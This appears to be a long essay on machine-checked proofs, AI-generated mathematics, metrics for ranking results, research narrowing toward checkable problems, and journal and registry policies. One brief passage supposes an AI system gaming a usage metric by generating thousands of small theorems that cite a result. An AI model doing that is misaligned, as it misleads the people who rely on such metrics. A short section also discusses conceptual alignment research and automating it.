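One of DeMillo and Lipton's three objections to machine-checked proofs is that somebody has to check the definitions. Euler's formula says that a solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count its corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Euler had not excluded such shapes, and mathematicians took another century to find a definition that did. This is a good argument for statement audits. DeMillo and Lipton also predict that the definitions behind truly interesting theorems will never settle, so formal provers will always report failure. The complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a clear counterexample.

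They also object that readers have to trust a long chain of software, including the language model that wrote the proof. They are wrong to include the model, because a kernel checks a proof the same way whoever or whatever produced it. The kernel itself can have bugs, as the false Collatz proof showed, but readers can reduce that risk by using independent and verified checkers.

A machine check gives the reader a single bit of information, verified or not verified, as DeMillo and Lipton point out. This objection would remain even if the definitions were right and Lean had no bugs. Mathematicians want proofs because they can reuse the techniques on other problems. For example, Erdős and Selberg found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem in the 1940s, about half a century after others first proved it. Mathematicians greatly valued the second proof, even though a machine check would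 have given the same result for both.

A machine's proof can be useful even if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. DeMillo and Lipton conclude that such a proof has essentially no use, but the Unique Games proof is a counterexample. They partly answer this by saying that theorems conditional on a conjecture are valuable whether or not the conjecture is true. This is right about the techniques in those theorems, but someone deciding whether to keep searching for a better algorithm needs to know if the conjecture holds.

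In 1979, the same readers who made a theorem believable also worked out its uses. Benjamin Friedman's Proofs and Prompts describes a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, and Lean as a mechanical sceptic. Lean's kernel can therefore justify believing a theorem whose proof nobody has read, but people still have to read the proof to learn from it.

### Theorems as a proxy for ideas

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published less than four weeks before the October release, contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics. The medallists say that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, and that other mathematicians would then simplify the solution over many years until students could learn it from a textbook. They therefore call problem-solving a "tool and proxy"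 for understanding. They say AI companies use it as a benchmark and often announce solutions too quickly to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. Within five days, more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis explains why the proxy worked. Mathematicians create value by inventing concepts, but get jobs and prizes for proving theorems. This was reasonable while people could rarely prove a hard theorem without a new concept. Bessis, a former research mathematician, gives the example of a preprint he never submitted to a journal. Its main theorem was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions, which later appeared in a 700-page book. But his reputation came from another paper, in which he used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture.

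A kernel could confirm both of his theorems but not the value of the definitions. A definition is neither true nor false, so a kernel can check only that it is well formed.

Bessis expects formal mathematics to split into Mathlib, which people can read, and what he calls "Mathslop", results known to be correct through proofs no human has understood. He imagined a company proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2 million lines of Lean. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the actual proof has 17.4 million lines and also covers the more general version of the hypothesis.

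Not all mathematicians rank understanding above solving problems. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who, like him, seek understanding in order to solve problems. He doesn't want to tell the second group that their attitude is wrong.

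Gowers also gives an example of what people can gain from a problem without solving it. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He discovered that taking differences of nth powers n times always gives a constant, 1 × 2 × … × n. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but it later helped him understand polynomials.

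In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but points out that for decades universities and journals have rewarded researchers for producing papers. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to change this.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already use many theorems whose proofs they have not fully digested, so machine-checked theorems give them more to build on. Mathematicians do work this way, but when they rely on a human proof, they can often ask someone who understands it whether a slightly different version of the theorem would hold. With a machine proof that no one has read, they can safely use only the version in the formal statement. This is less of a drawback than it would have been a few years ago, because an AI system may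 be able to prove the other version too.

### Digesting a machine's proof

People can also read a machine's proof later. The unit distance problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly 1 apart among n points on a plane. Erdős conjectured that this number grows barely faster than n, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, it stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arbitrarily large sets of points with more than n^(1+ε) such pairs for some fixed ε > 0.

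In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published what they call a digested version of the model's proof. They traced the argument to earlier ideas in number theory and identified what was new, which was to use number systems of ever higher degree instead of a single fixed one. They also simplified the construction, which had used many prime numbers at once, after Will Sawin, a coauthor, noticed that a single prime was enough.

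Other mathematicians could then improve the result. The digested proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Sawin soon raised it to 1.014. In June, *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) raised it to 1.0152, provided that Sawin's criterion applies exactly as he stated it. In July, Tao wrote his own digest of the constructions. *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026), a paper on a related question, cites Tao's digest.

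This is the best evidence that people can learn from a machine's proof, but it was an unusually favourable case. The problem was famous, the proof was in ordinary mathematical prose, and nine specialists were willing to work on it. If each of the 372 problems in the October release needed nine readers, mathematicians would have to do more than 3,300 readings. A Lean check makes them less likely to spend weeks on a wrong argument. They can also spread the work over many years, since a correct proof stays correct, but somebody has to decide which proofs to read first.

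### Signals that a computer could calculate

Software could help to rank results for readers, using information that is easy to collect.

One test is **whether somebody posed the problem beforehand**. It correctly picks out the Unique Games Conjecture, but every conjecture in the OEIS would pass too. Knowing who posed the problem helps less than one might expect. Erdős posed a problem in 1981 that is now listed as Problem 1102 on a website of his problems, and Quanta Magazine reports that its page received its first comment in October 2025. Counting the theorems people had already proved on the assumption that the conjecture was true would be more informative.

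A company could manipulate this signal by proving a theorem privately, having someone post it as a conjecture, and announcing the proof a month later. Years of work on the problem by several independent people would be harder to fake. The signal also misses valuable results that nobody had asked for, including new definitions like Bessis's.

One measure of a result's importance is **how many later proofs use it**. Lean records which theorems each proof depends on, so software can count these uses exactly. The follow-up papers on unit distances suggest that use reflects importance. However, a simple count would probably put facts like a + 0 = a at the top and Fermat's Last Theorem near the bottom, since few other theorems depend on it. Bill Thurston, a Fields medallist whom Bessis quotes, said that such famous theorems matter for the mathematics they led people to develop, not for what they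 state. The count also takes time to build up, so it can't help anyone choose what to read in the week of a release.

An AI system could quickly inflate the number of times a result is used by generating thousands of small theorems that cite it. Counting only uses by unrelated authors, or only uses that Mathlib's reviewers have accepted, would make this harder. But if only uses in Mathlib count, most AI-written results will score zero until somebody has time to clean them up for inclusion.

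A short statement with a long proof may be a deep theorem. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fits this pattern, but much of its length came from missing background. Long computations can fit it too without being interesting. DeMillo and Lipton mention calculating π to the trillionth digit, which would give a one-line statement with an enormous proof.

The ratio also tends to fall as people understand a theorem better. But the unit distance result became more useful when Alon and colleagues found a simpler argument. Anyone can also raise the ratio by padding a proof, and copied passages already make the Fermat proof longer than it needs to be. Software could use the shortest known proof instead, but finding a much shorter one may take as much work as finding the first.

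An unusually short or cheap proof is probably more useful as a warning. The first two OEIS mistakes people noticed had cost about a dollar or less, so a surprisingly easy answer to an open problem is a good reason to check its formal statement.

**A model's rating of interest.** Gemini selected OEIS conjectures that it rated as interesting, yet nearly half concern sequences whose entries list no links or references. This is not a fair test of a model's judgment, because the prompt also told Gemini to avoid famous problems and to choose ones that a machine might be able to prove. For a proper test, experts could compare pairs of results, and a script could count how often the model chooses the same result as the experts.

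Even a model that agreed with experts on ordinary papers could fail once people started selecting results for their high ratings. A company could generate 1,000 equally dull theorems and, without writing anything misleading, submit only the one the model rated highest. That theorem's top rating would be due to luck, like the top score on a test set among many equally good systems.

Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, describes how someone could make money from a good rating model. Paper mills, which sell fake research papers, already account for at least 2% of submissions across the sciences. A new kind could use one model to find important questions and another to answer them, then sell authorship of the correct papers that result. A kernel would accept the proofs, and the results might matter, but the listed authors would have done none of the work. Some experts told him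 that this was plausible within a few years and that they had students working on algorithms to predict important problems.

DeMillo and Lipton propose a test that would be harder to automate. They challenge AI companies to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone to explain the result and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so acceptance would mean little, but mathematicians in the audience could decide whether the result deserved more of their time. The speaker would have to understand the proof well enough to defend it, which also makes the test hard to repeat hundreds of times. A talk could still mislead the audience about a result because, as Dolores-Cuenca notes, someone may present good work poorly out of nerves or because they are speaking a second language.

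## How research shifts toward what machines can check

In an old joke, a man looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because he can see better there, although he dropped them somewhere else. Researchers call it the streetlight effect when people study what is easy to measure instead of what they most want to know. Cheap machine checks could strengthen it in three ways:

- AI companies train their systems on problems whose answers a program can score, so the systems become most useful for those problems.
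- Researchers choose problems that AI systems can help with.
- Journals, conferences and funders reward work that they can check cheaply.

Each of these could narrow a field even if every accepted result were correct. They are hard to separate in practice. For example, a mathematician who moves into combinatorics because AI systems are good at it may also expect to publish faster.

### Training on answers that a program can score

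An AI company can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times, score every attempt with a program, and adjust the model to make successful kinds of answer more likely. Lean's kernel can score proofs this way. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about AI, calls automatic proof checking "an effectively unlimited source of feedback for training" (quoted in Collas, 2026, *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*). No kernel can score whether a definition is well chosen, and Collas thinks no AI system yet chooses good definitions.

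It is less clear how uneven this training makes the models' skills. Companies rarely publish what they train on, and skills learned on scored problems can carry over to others. In a test called First Proof, which Collas describes, mathematicians gave AI systems ten research problems and expert referees judged the answers. The systems solved seven. These problems had definite right answers, so the test doesn't show how well the models would choose a definition or a research direction.

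Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, argues that language models can prove difficult statements as well as find counterexamples, but he admits that he has no neat description of the problems that suit them. Thomas Bloom, who keeps track of solutions to Erdős's problems, told Physics World that AI does much better at some kinds of mathematics than others. To his knowledge, it had done nothing interesting in category theory, a very abstract branch. That may be out of date, since OpenAI's October release includes a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, which is closely related to category theory.

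### Uneven coverage of mathematics

In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) used a language model to record what authors disclosed about their use of AI in 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026. They counted AI use as substantive if it helped with the mathematics itself, for example by constructing a proof, and found 1,712 papers that met this definition.

In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) examined what people can state in Lean. They read all 207 papers that the *Annals*, a leading journal, published from 2020 to mid-2026, and rated how hard each main theorem would be to state in Lean. Over ten months they wrote 50 of the statements by hand, starting with the easiest but trying to cover many subjects.

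| Branch | Preprints with substantive AI use | *Annals* papers stated in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 11.7% | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Number theory | 8.0% | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Group theory | 6.5% | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Algebraic geometry | 6.5% | 8 of 54 (15%) |
| Probability | 6.4% | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Differential geometry | 3.9% | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Partial differential equations | 2.2% | 2 of 29 (7%) |
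| Dynamical systems | 1.9% | 4 of 21 (19%) |

The branches come in roughly the same order in both columns, but gaps in Lean's libraries probably don't explain most of the difference in AI use, since only 427 of the 1,712 papers used AI for formalization or verification. A more likely explanation is that many problems in combinatorics need few definitions, which makes them easier to give to a language model and easier to write in Lean. Jin and colleagues note that branches may also differ in how willing authors are to disclose AI use, and their data can't separate these causes.

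According to Browning and colleagues, theorems in symplectic geometry, Lie theory and several other areas are often essentially impossible even to state in Lean. The team stated no results from the 16 papers on topological groups and Lie groups. Mathematicians' writing habits add to the difficulty. For example, a paper on partial differential equations may refer to a "solution" without specifying which of several standard definitions it means.

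### Scientists who use AI study a narrower range of subjects

The largest study of how AI affects researchers' choice of subject is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts.

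Another model turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The team repeatedly drew samples of AI papers and of other papers, and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. It was also shorter in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A single odd paper can determine the farthest distance, but a measure of how evenly papers spread across subjects also showed more concentration among AI papers.

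Hao and colleagues write in their summary that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics by 4.63%, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports. AI papers cover a narrower range than other papers, but they made up only 0.75% of the total, so science as a whole may cover as many subjects as it would have without them. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also predate large language models.

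Their evidence about why AI papers cluster is more relevant to the streetlight effect. Scientists used AI more in subjects with more available data, while a subject's popularity, earlier citations and funding priority had almost no relation to AI use. Scientists also had a strong personal incentive to choose subjects where AI worked. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations.

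Methods are changing in the same direction. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that the use of deep learning has grown faster than overall scientific output since 2015. The use of linear and logistic regression, which scientists often choose to estimate how one factor relates to another, has stagnated or grown more slowly than output. Researchers can score a prediction directly on a held-out test set, which they can't do in the same way for an explanation.

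*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that research that adopts AI scores higher on several measures of novelty and citation impact. This seems to contradict the finding that such papers, as a group, gather around subjects with plenty of data, but both can be true because individual papers may still combine ideas in unusual ways.

### How benchmarks concentrate machine learning

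Results in machine learning have been easy to check by machine for much longer than results in mathematics. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which datasets researchers used in 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as recognising faces. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if researchers use five datasets 58, 19, 12, 7 and 4 times, the coefficient is 0.60 with the study's correction for small samples.

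By 2020, the median coefficient across tasks was also 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task's research community, the team estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, although the rise was smaller in language processing. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers often borrowed datasets from other tasks, and only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset made for that purpose.

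Koch and colleagues think benchmarks became so dominant partly because they let the field rely less on slower methods such as peer review. A reviewer can compare two scores in seconds. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarizes a later argument by Koch and Peterson that the reliance on benchmarks favoured deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with more data and computing, and helped push out methods such as support vector machines after about 2014. Deep learning also worked better on many practical problems, so it is hard to know how much the benchmarks mattered. *Position* (2026) makes the broader criticism that machine learning researchers judge work by benchmark numbers or formal guarantees rather than by its ideas.

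Researchers' favourite datasets do change. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that use of ImageNet peaked in 2022, as attention moved to language models and reasoning. But influence over benchmarks is still concentrated. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) examined a registry of 248 benchmarks and estimated each institution's influence from citations and software use. The Gini coefficient for influence was 0.89, and three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks. Because the 0.89 measures who makes influential benchmarks rather than which ones researchers use, it does not show that concentration in use has risen from 0.60.

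Too little concentration on shared benchmarks also causes problems. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) looked at 143 papers on AI models for satellite images and similar data. Of these, 35% used none of the ten most popular benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Without shared tests, nobody can tell which of these models is best.

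### Conceptual questions in alignment

Alignment has many problems that a program can score, such as how often a model flatters its users. It also has conceptual ones, such as what would count as a hidden aim, or when evidence from today's models applies to much stronger ones. The worry is that AI agents will make rapid progress on the measurable problems but much less on the conceptual ones.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, used the streetlight story in the 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment* to argue that most people in the field had chosen tractable problems over the ones that matter most. Wentworth was criticizing human researchers, while the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed automating the research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Experiments give feedback that people can use to train and evaluate AI researchers, whereas conceptual arguments are harder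 to evaluate. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful, because automated experiments could also help people learn how to make AI systems trustworthy enough for conceptual work.

So far the evidence shows only that agents can do well on measurable problems. Anthropic's agents did well at weak-to-strong training and at reducing bad behaviour, but in each case people had chosen a problem with an automatic score. The experiments don't show how the agents would do on conceptual questions, or whether human researchers are spending less time on such questions. To test the first, researchers could give agents both kinds of problem and have experts judge the answers without knowing who wrote them.

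On PAPERBENCHX, the test of scientific simulations, GPT-6 Astra was better at running simulations than at showing that the output supported a paper's claim. This is only weak evidence, because interpreting a simulation is very different from deciding what deception means.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved towards cybersecurity, which may be an example of the shift among funders, although its managers had other reasons for the change. The move will have been a sensible first step if verified firewalls lead to tools for harder problems.

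### When starting under the light makes sense

Starting with checkable results is reasonable if the range of such results grows, and in mathematics it is growing quickly. Partial differential equations are near the bottom of the table above, yet OpenAI has since proved a major result about one set of them, the Navier–Stokes equations. Leech and colleagues report that the October release covers most broad areas of mathematics, and that only 78 of its 372 results are counterexamples.

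The *Annals* statements show how writing definitions widens the range of results that machines can check. By October 2, people had submitted accepted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems, most within weeks of release. These included 28 of the 36 theorems that Browning and colleagues had rated easiest to state, and all 11 in the next group. Once somebody had written the definitions, the theorems that were slightly harder to state were no harder for AI systems to prove.

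Formal tools also create new research topics, such as compact proofs about neural networks and Hex, a family of libraries for computer algebra. According to Lean FRO, people write the specifications for Hex, and AI agents write both the programs and the proofs that the programs are correct. The results already compete with the best unverified software.

Fields also narrow without machine checks. Collas retells the mathematician Bill Thurston's account of his early work on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Thurston proved so many results that within a couple of years other mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the subject, although he thought plenty remained to discover.

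Computer science has narrowed around a successful method. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, measured how unevenly 7.2 million papers used important keywords. This unevenness, expressed as a Gini coefficient, was nearly constant from 1990 to 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years. Of 918,862 moves by researchers between AI, computer systems and theory, 54% were into AI, so there were at least 70,000 more moves into AI than out of it. The team found a similar cycle in structural biology after cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging molecules. In both fields, researchers may simply have followed a method that worked.

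Expert taste can also keep checkable work out of a shared library. *Sequencelib* (2026) describes an attempt to add results about Sylvester's sequence to the Mathlib library. After discussion with the maintainers, the contributors decided that the results did not belong there and started a separate library.

### How a programme could notice the drift

Someone running a research programme can start by listing the questions it exists to answer, before finding out which ones AI can help with. The programme can then record how much time and computing goes to each. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the topics' shares of the effort, a simple summary is the effective number of topics:

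```
1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)
```

Four topics with equal shares of effort give 4. Shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 3.3, and shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% give 1.4. A fall in this number is a warning, but it may be harmless if agents have made one topic very easy to work on. If total effort grows tenfold while a topic's share drops from 20% to 5%, the topic still gets two and a half times as much effort. Total effort is therefore worth recording too, with experts' hours counted separately from agents' hours, because an agent's hour on a conceptual question may not replace an expert's.

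The manager also has to ask what the scored tasks leave out. AI formalized proofs for 40 of the 50 *Annals* statements, which is 80% of the statements but only 19% as a share of all 207 papers. Readers can make this comparison because Browning and colleagues rated every paper before choosing any, and reported that they wrote statements for none of the 74 papers in the two hardest groups.

An alignment programme could do something similar with real incidents by sampling user-reported problems every few months and calculating what share its benchmarks would have detected. If benchmark scores kept rising while that share fell, the benchmarks would be drifting away from the problems they were meant to represent.

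### Remedies that people have tried

The *Annals* project, paid for by a philanthropic fund for AI and mathematics, is an attempt to widen the range of mathematics that machines can check. The team added definitions of general interest to Mathlib so that others can reuse them. This worked for theorems just beyond what Mathlib covered, since 14 of the 50 statements were above the easiest level, but it has not yet worked for the hardest areas. The work also needs careful checking, because AI audits found mistakes in 11 of the statements after people had reviewed them by hand.

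Tau Ceti is a faster attempt, in which AI systems build a reusable library and people decide what to include. Axiom Math's classification of finite simple groups already relies on it, so the library has made at least one very large theorem easier to state, although its definitions still need an audit.

In machine learning, NeurIPS introduced a separate track for papers about datasets and benchmarks, which rewards researchers for making new tests. Koch and colleagues welcomed the track but doubted that it would be enough, and recommended funding for less wealthy institutions to make datasets. In the registry that Cebrian and colleagues studied, the number of benchmark categories grew from one in 2016 to fourteen by 2024, while influence remained concentrated. This doesn't show how concentrated influence would have been without the track. In Cebrian and colleagues' simulation, a faster supply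 of new benchmarks reduced concentration, while stronger penalties for overfitting had little effect.

Funding reserved for conceptual questions is harder to evaluate because there is no agreed measure of success. A funder could ask experts from rival schools of thought to judge the work after several years, but their verdict would depend partly on what is fashionable among experts, a problem that machine checks avoid.

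Some rules meant to relieve reviewers could narrow research further. Several large conferences now ask authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this with 100 scientists, five of whom submit about ten times as many papers as the others. Those five do 5% of the reviewing if everyone has the same chance of being a reviewer, but their expected share rises to about 31% at the simulation's middle setting. They tend to prefer papers close to their own interests, so the accepted papers cluster around fewer topics. The model is very simplified, and Lu and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a forecast. A conference that adopts the rule could check for this narrowing by comparing the range of accepted topics before and after.

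## Setting the rules for what gets checked and read

An editor, funder or archive has to decide whether passing a machine check should earn a paper a place in a public database, quicker review, or a specialist's time. Some existing rules don't involve a machine check. Under its *Moderation Policy*, SocArXiv, a social science preprint server, doesn't judge the quality of the papers it accepts, but it bans people who waste its volunteer moderators' time with AI-produced papers that lack original content. The ban protects the moderators, but a wrong paper with an original idea would still get in.

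The machine learning journal TMLR judges papers on whether the evidence supports the claims and whether at least some readers would be interested, according to its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*. A modest result can pass. The journal uses separate labels, such as "Featured", for papers that may be especially significant, according to its *Acceptance Criteria*. A journal of this kind could use a machine for part of the evidence check and have people award the labels.

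### Archives of checked proofs

The Archive of Formal Proofs has collected proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle for about two decades. It works like a journal, with Isabelle checking the proofs and referees reviewing each submission. In a listing of 50 entries from 2026, one team of three wrote 33, ranging from classical geometry to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Each entry adds to the referees' work, whether or not the team used AI.

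Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs, leaves more of the work to machines. Kim Morrison launched it in August 2026, according to Lean FRO. Terence Tao, who is on its scientific advisory board, explains in *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, that people who don't know Lean well have trouble telling whether a repository proves what its authors claim. The steps below come from Palomar's template for authors and, for the review in step 4, from *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026).

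1. The author prepares a repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. One file of at most 1,000 lines states the theorems, with `sorry` in place of each proof. A second file links the statements to their proofs, and a third records the sources, the authors, the use of AI and any earlier review.
2. The author submits the 40-character code of a commit, which is a fixed snapshot of the repository.
3. Palomar scans the source files and rejects the submission if any file has more than 10,000 lines. It then runs Comparator, with nanoda and con-ron as additional kernels.
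4. An automated review judges whether the formal statements match the claims in words, whether the author has disclosed enough, and whether the result is of research interest.
5. Palomar publishes the accepted version with its reports. An author who wants to update it has to go through the process again.

The statement file may import definitions only from Lean itself and the libraries Mathlib, Tau Ceti and CSLib. Palomar prominently flags imports from the last two because they give readers more definitions to trust. The template includes a toy theorem that passes the mechanical check but isn't interesting enough for the registry.

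One registered paper, *Greedy Uniformity on Trees* (2026), received the trust level "high". The paper notes that registration is neither peer review nor a ruling on who proved the theorem first. On Hacker News, readers quoted Tao's comparison of Palomar to a preprint server, and some objected that Palomar accepts only GitHub repositories.

Other archives divide the work differently:

| Archive | Who judges the formal statements | Who keeps the proofs working with new software |
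|---|---|---|
| Archive of Formal Proofs | Referees | The archive |
| Mathlib | Human reviewers | Its community |
| Palomar | Automated review | Authors, by resubmitting |
| Lean Pool | AI review, overseen by maintainers | AI agents |
| Tau Ceti | AI reviewers, following plans that people have approved | AI agents |

The last column can involve a lot of work. When Lean Pool moved to Lean 4.34.0, 97 of its 191 projects stopped compiling until somebody repaired them.

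LeanFrontier goes further than any of these, because nobody reads the mathematics before the library accepts it. In *VibeRegistry / slopnet*, a post on the Lean community's forum, GasStationManager (2026) proposed VibeRegistry, which instead lets human experts sign off on the statements.

AI review costs less than expert review. The median cost of a report was $0.20 in Lean Pool's first review system. For six reports from a later system, the median was equivalent to $89, still far below the $800 estimated earlier for an eight-hour statement audit. But Ilin did not have experts label the reports as right or wrong, so their error rate is unknown, and an editor can't yet rely on an AI report in place of the audit.

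### Requiring or rewarding formal proofs

Some mathematicians have proposed requiring formal proofs only for AI-generated mathematics. The advantage is that people who produce papers cheaply would pay to check them. But it is hard to decide which papers count as AI-generated, because the AI may have found the whole proof or only a reference. Editors also can't tell when authors leave out their use of AI. If disclosing it costs an author $2,000, some will stop doing so, and their papers will avoid the requirement.

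Requiring formal proofs from everyone removes this temptation but costs much more. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year and formalizing each costs $2,000, about the average for Theo's seven papers. Authors would pay $2 million a year, and the journal would need another $800,000 for statement audits. Mathematicians without grants might not be able to submit at all. The rule would also shut out correct papers in fields that still lack definitions in Lean, such as partial differential equations.

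A journal could instead make formal proofs voluntary and review papers that include them faster. Referees would save time because they could concentrate on the statement and its significance. But giving these papers priority can delay the others. Suppose referees have 200 hours a month, an ordinary paper takes 20 hours, and one with a formal proof takes 8. With only ordinary papers to review, they can finish ten a month. If 20 papers with formal proofs arrive and go first, they take 160 hours, leaving time for only two ordinary papers. The journal could prevent this by reserving a fixed share of its referees' hours for papers without formal proofs.

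### Auditing a random sample

Another option is to check a few papers thoroughly. Formalizing 50 of the 1,000 papers and doing a statement audit on each would cost the journal or its funder $140,000, or $2,800 per paper. This would catch errors only in those 50 papers. The other 950 would benefit only if the chance of an audit changed what authors do.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models this incentive. Reviewers check a share v of papers thoroughly and judge the rest by superficial signs of quality, such as a small benchmark gain. Authors divide their effort between making a paper right and making it look good. Suppose the first hour spent on making it right adds 5 points to its score, and an hour of polishing adds 6 points if nobody checks. Without audits, authors do best by only polishing. The same is true if v is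 5%, because an hour of polishing still adds 5.7 points on average. If v is 20%, that average falls to 4.8 points, so authors do better by spending at least some time on making the paper right. AI makes polishing more effective, which raises the audit rate needed to change what authors do.

The model also gives the correlation between a paper's score and its true quality:

```
1 / √(1 + (1 − v)² × r)
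```

Here r is the variance of reviewers' errors when they rely on superficial signs, divided by the variance of true quality. If r is 1, the correlation is 0.71 without audits and 0.78 when v is 20%. However, the formula assumes that every paper gets a blend of the two kinds of score, whereas in a random audit reviewers check some papers fully and the rest not at all. The term (1 − v)² should therefore be (1 − v), which lowers the 0.78 to 0.75. Random audits are thus more useful for changing authors' behaviour than for sorting papers.

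A journal can strengthen the incentive by punishing fabrication. With a 5% audit rate, the penalty must exceed 19 times what the author gains from an unaudited paper. That penalty would be unfair to an honest author whose experiment gave a different number because of a software change, so a person should examine each failure before the journal imposes it.

| Rule | Who pays | What still gets through | What it wrongly shuts out |
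|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs for AI-generated mathematics | Authors who disclose AI use | Papers that hide AI use; valid proofs of the wrong statement | Correct AI-assisted work in fields that lack definitions |
| Formal proofs for everyone | All authors, plus the journal for audits | Valid proofs of the wrong statement; trivial theorems | Correct work in those fields, and authors who can't afford the cost |
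| Faster review for checked papers | Authors who choose it, plus the journal for audits | Trivial theorems, unless referees judge significance | Nothing formally, but other papers may wait much longer |
| Random audits | The journal or its funder | Most errors in unaudited papers | Sound work that fails a rerun for technical reasons |

You et al. don't recommend relying on occasional audits. If submissions double and checking capacity stays the same, v halves. They want AI tools to check evidence, which raises v, rather than predict the score a human reviewer would give.

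### Rejecting wrong papers before experts read them

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built an AI filter for cases where right answers are rare and experts don't want to miss one. They tried to make it reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting at most 5% of right ones. In the terms used earlier, this means making f as low as possible while keeping q at 95% or above. Maximizing the share of correct decisions would be a poor goal here, because if 95% of submissions are wrong, a filter can be right 95% of the time by rejecting everything.

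OSVerify separates finding possible errors from confirming them. A model reads the solution as a whole and in parts, and lists anything that looks wrong. A second model then checks each suspected error 16 times to judge whether it is real and whether it invalidates the solution. The system rejects the solution if enough of the 16 checks on any one error find that it does. Without the second step, the system would reject good solutions when the first model listed many imaginary errors.

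The tests used mathematics problems with known answers and did not use a proof assistant. Across three sets of problems, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer wrong solutions to read than a simple vote among 16 AI reviews. Training the second model increased the reduction to 57%. On research-level problems, voting rejected 35.9% of wrong solutions, OSVerify rejected 58.0%, and OSVerify after training rejected 62.3%.

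If one submission in 20 is correct, experts without a filter read 20 papers for each correct one. At the research-level rates, they would read about 14 with voting, 9 with OSVerify and 8 or 9 after training. This is a useful saving, but most of what they read would still be wrong. The team chose the rejection thresholds on the same problems it used for testing, so the filter might reject more than 5% of correct papers elsewhere. A journal would need to set its own threshold using papers it knows to be correct. The team deliberately used weak models, so stronger ones may do better.

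In a separate trial with stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions held after corrections. A journal that rejected every paper with a real error would have rejected all 11, so a filter must rate the seriousness of errors as reliably as it finds them.

### What authors should disclose

Kallel and El Louadi propose replacing the single word "verified" with four levels of assurance:

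1. A kernel has checked the proof.
2. The authors have also put the formal statements in separate files, ready for an audit.
3. A named expert has audited the statements.
4. Somebody has also published an argument that the code and the claim in words mean the same thing.

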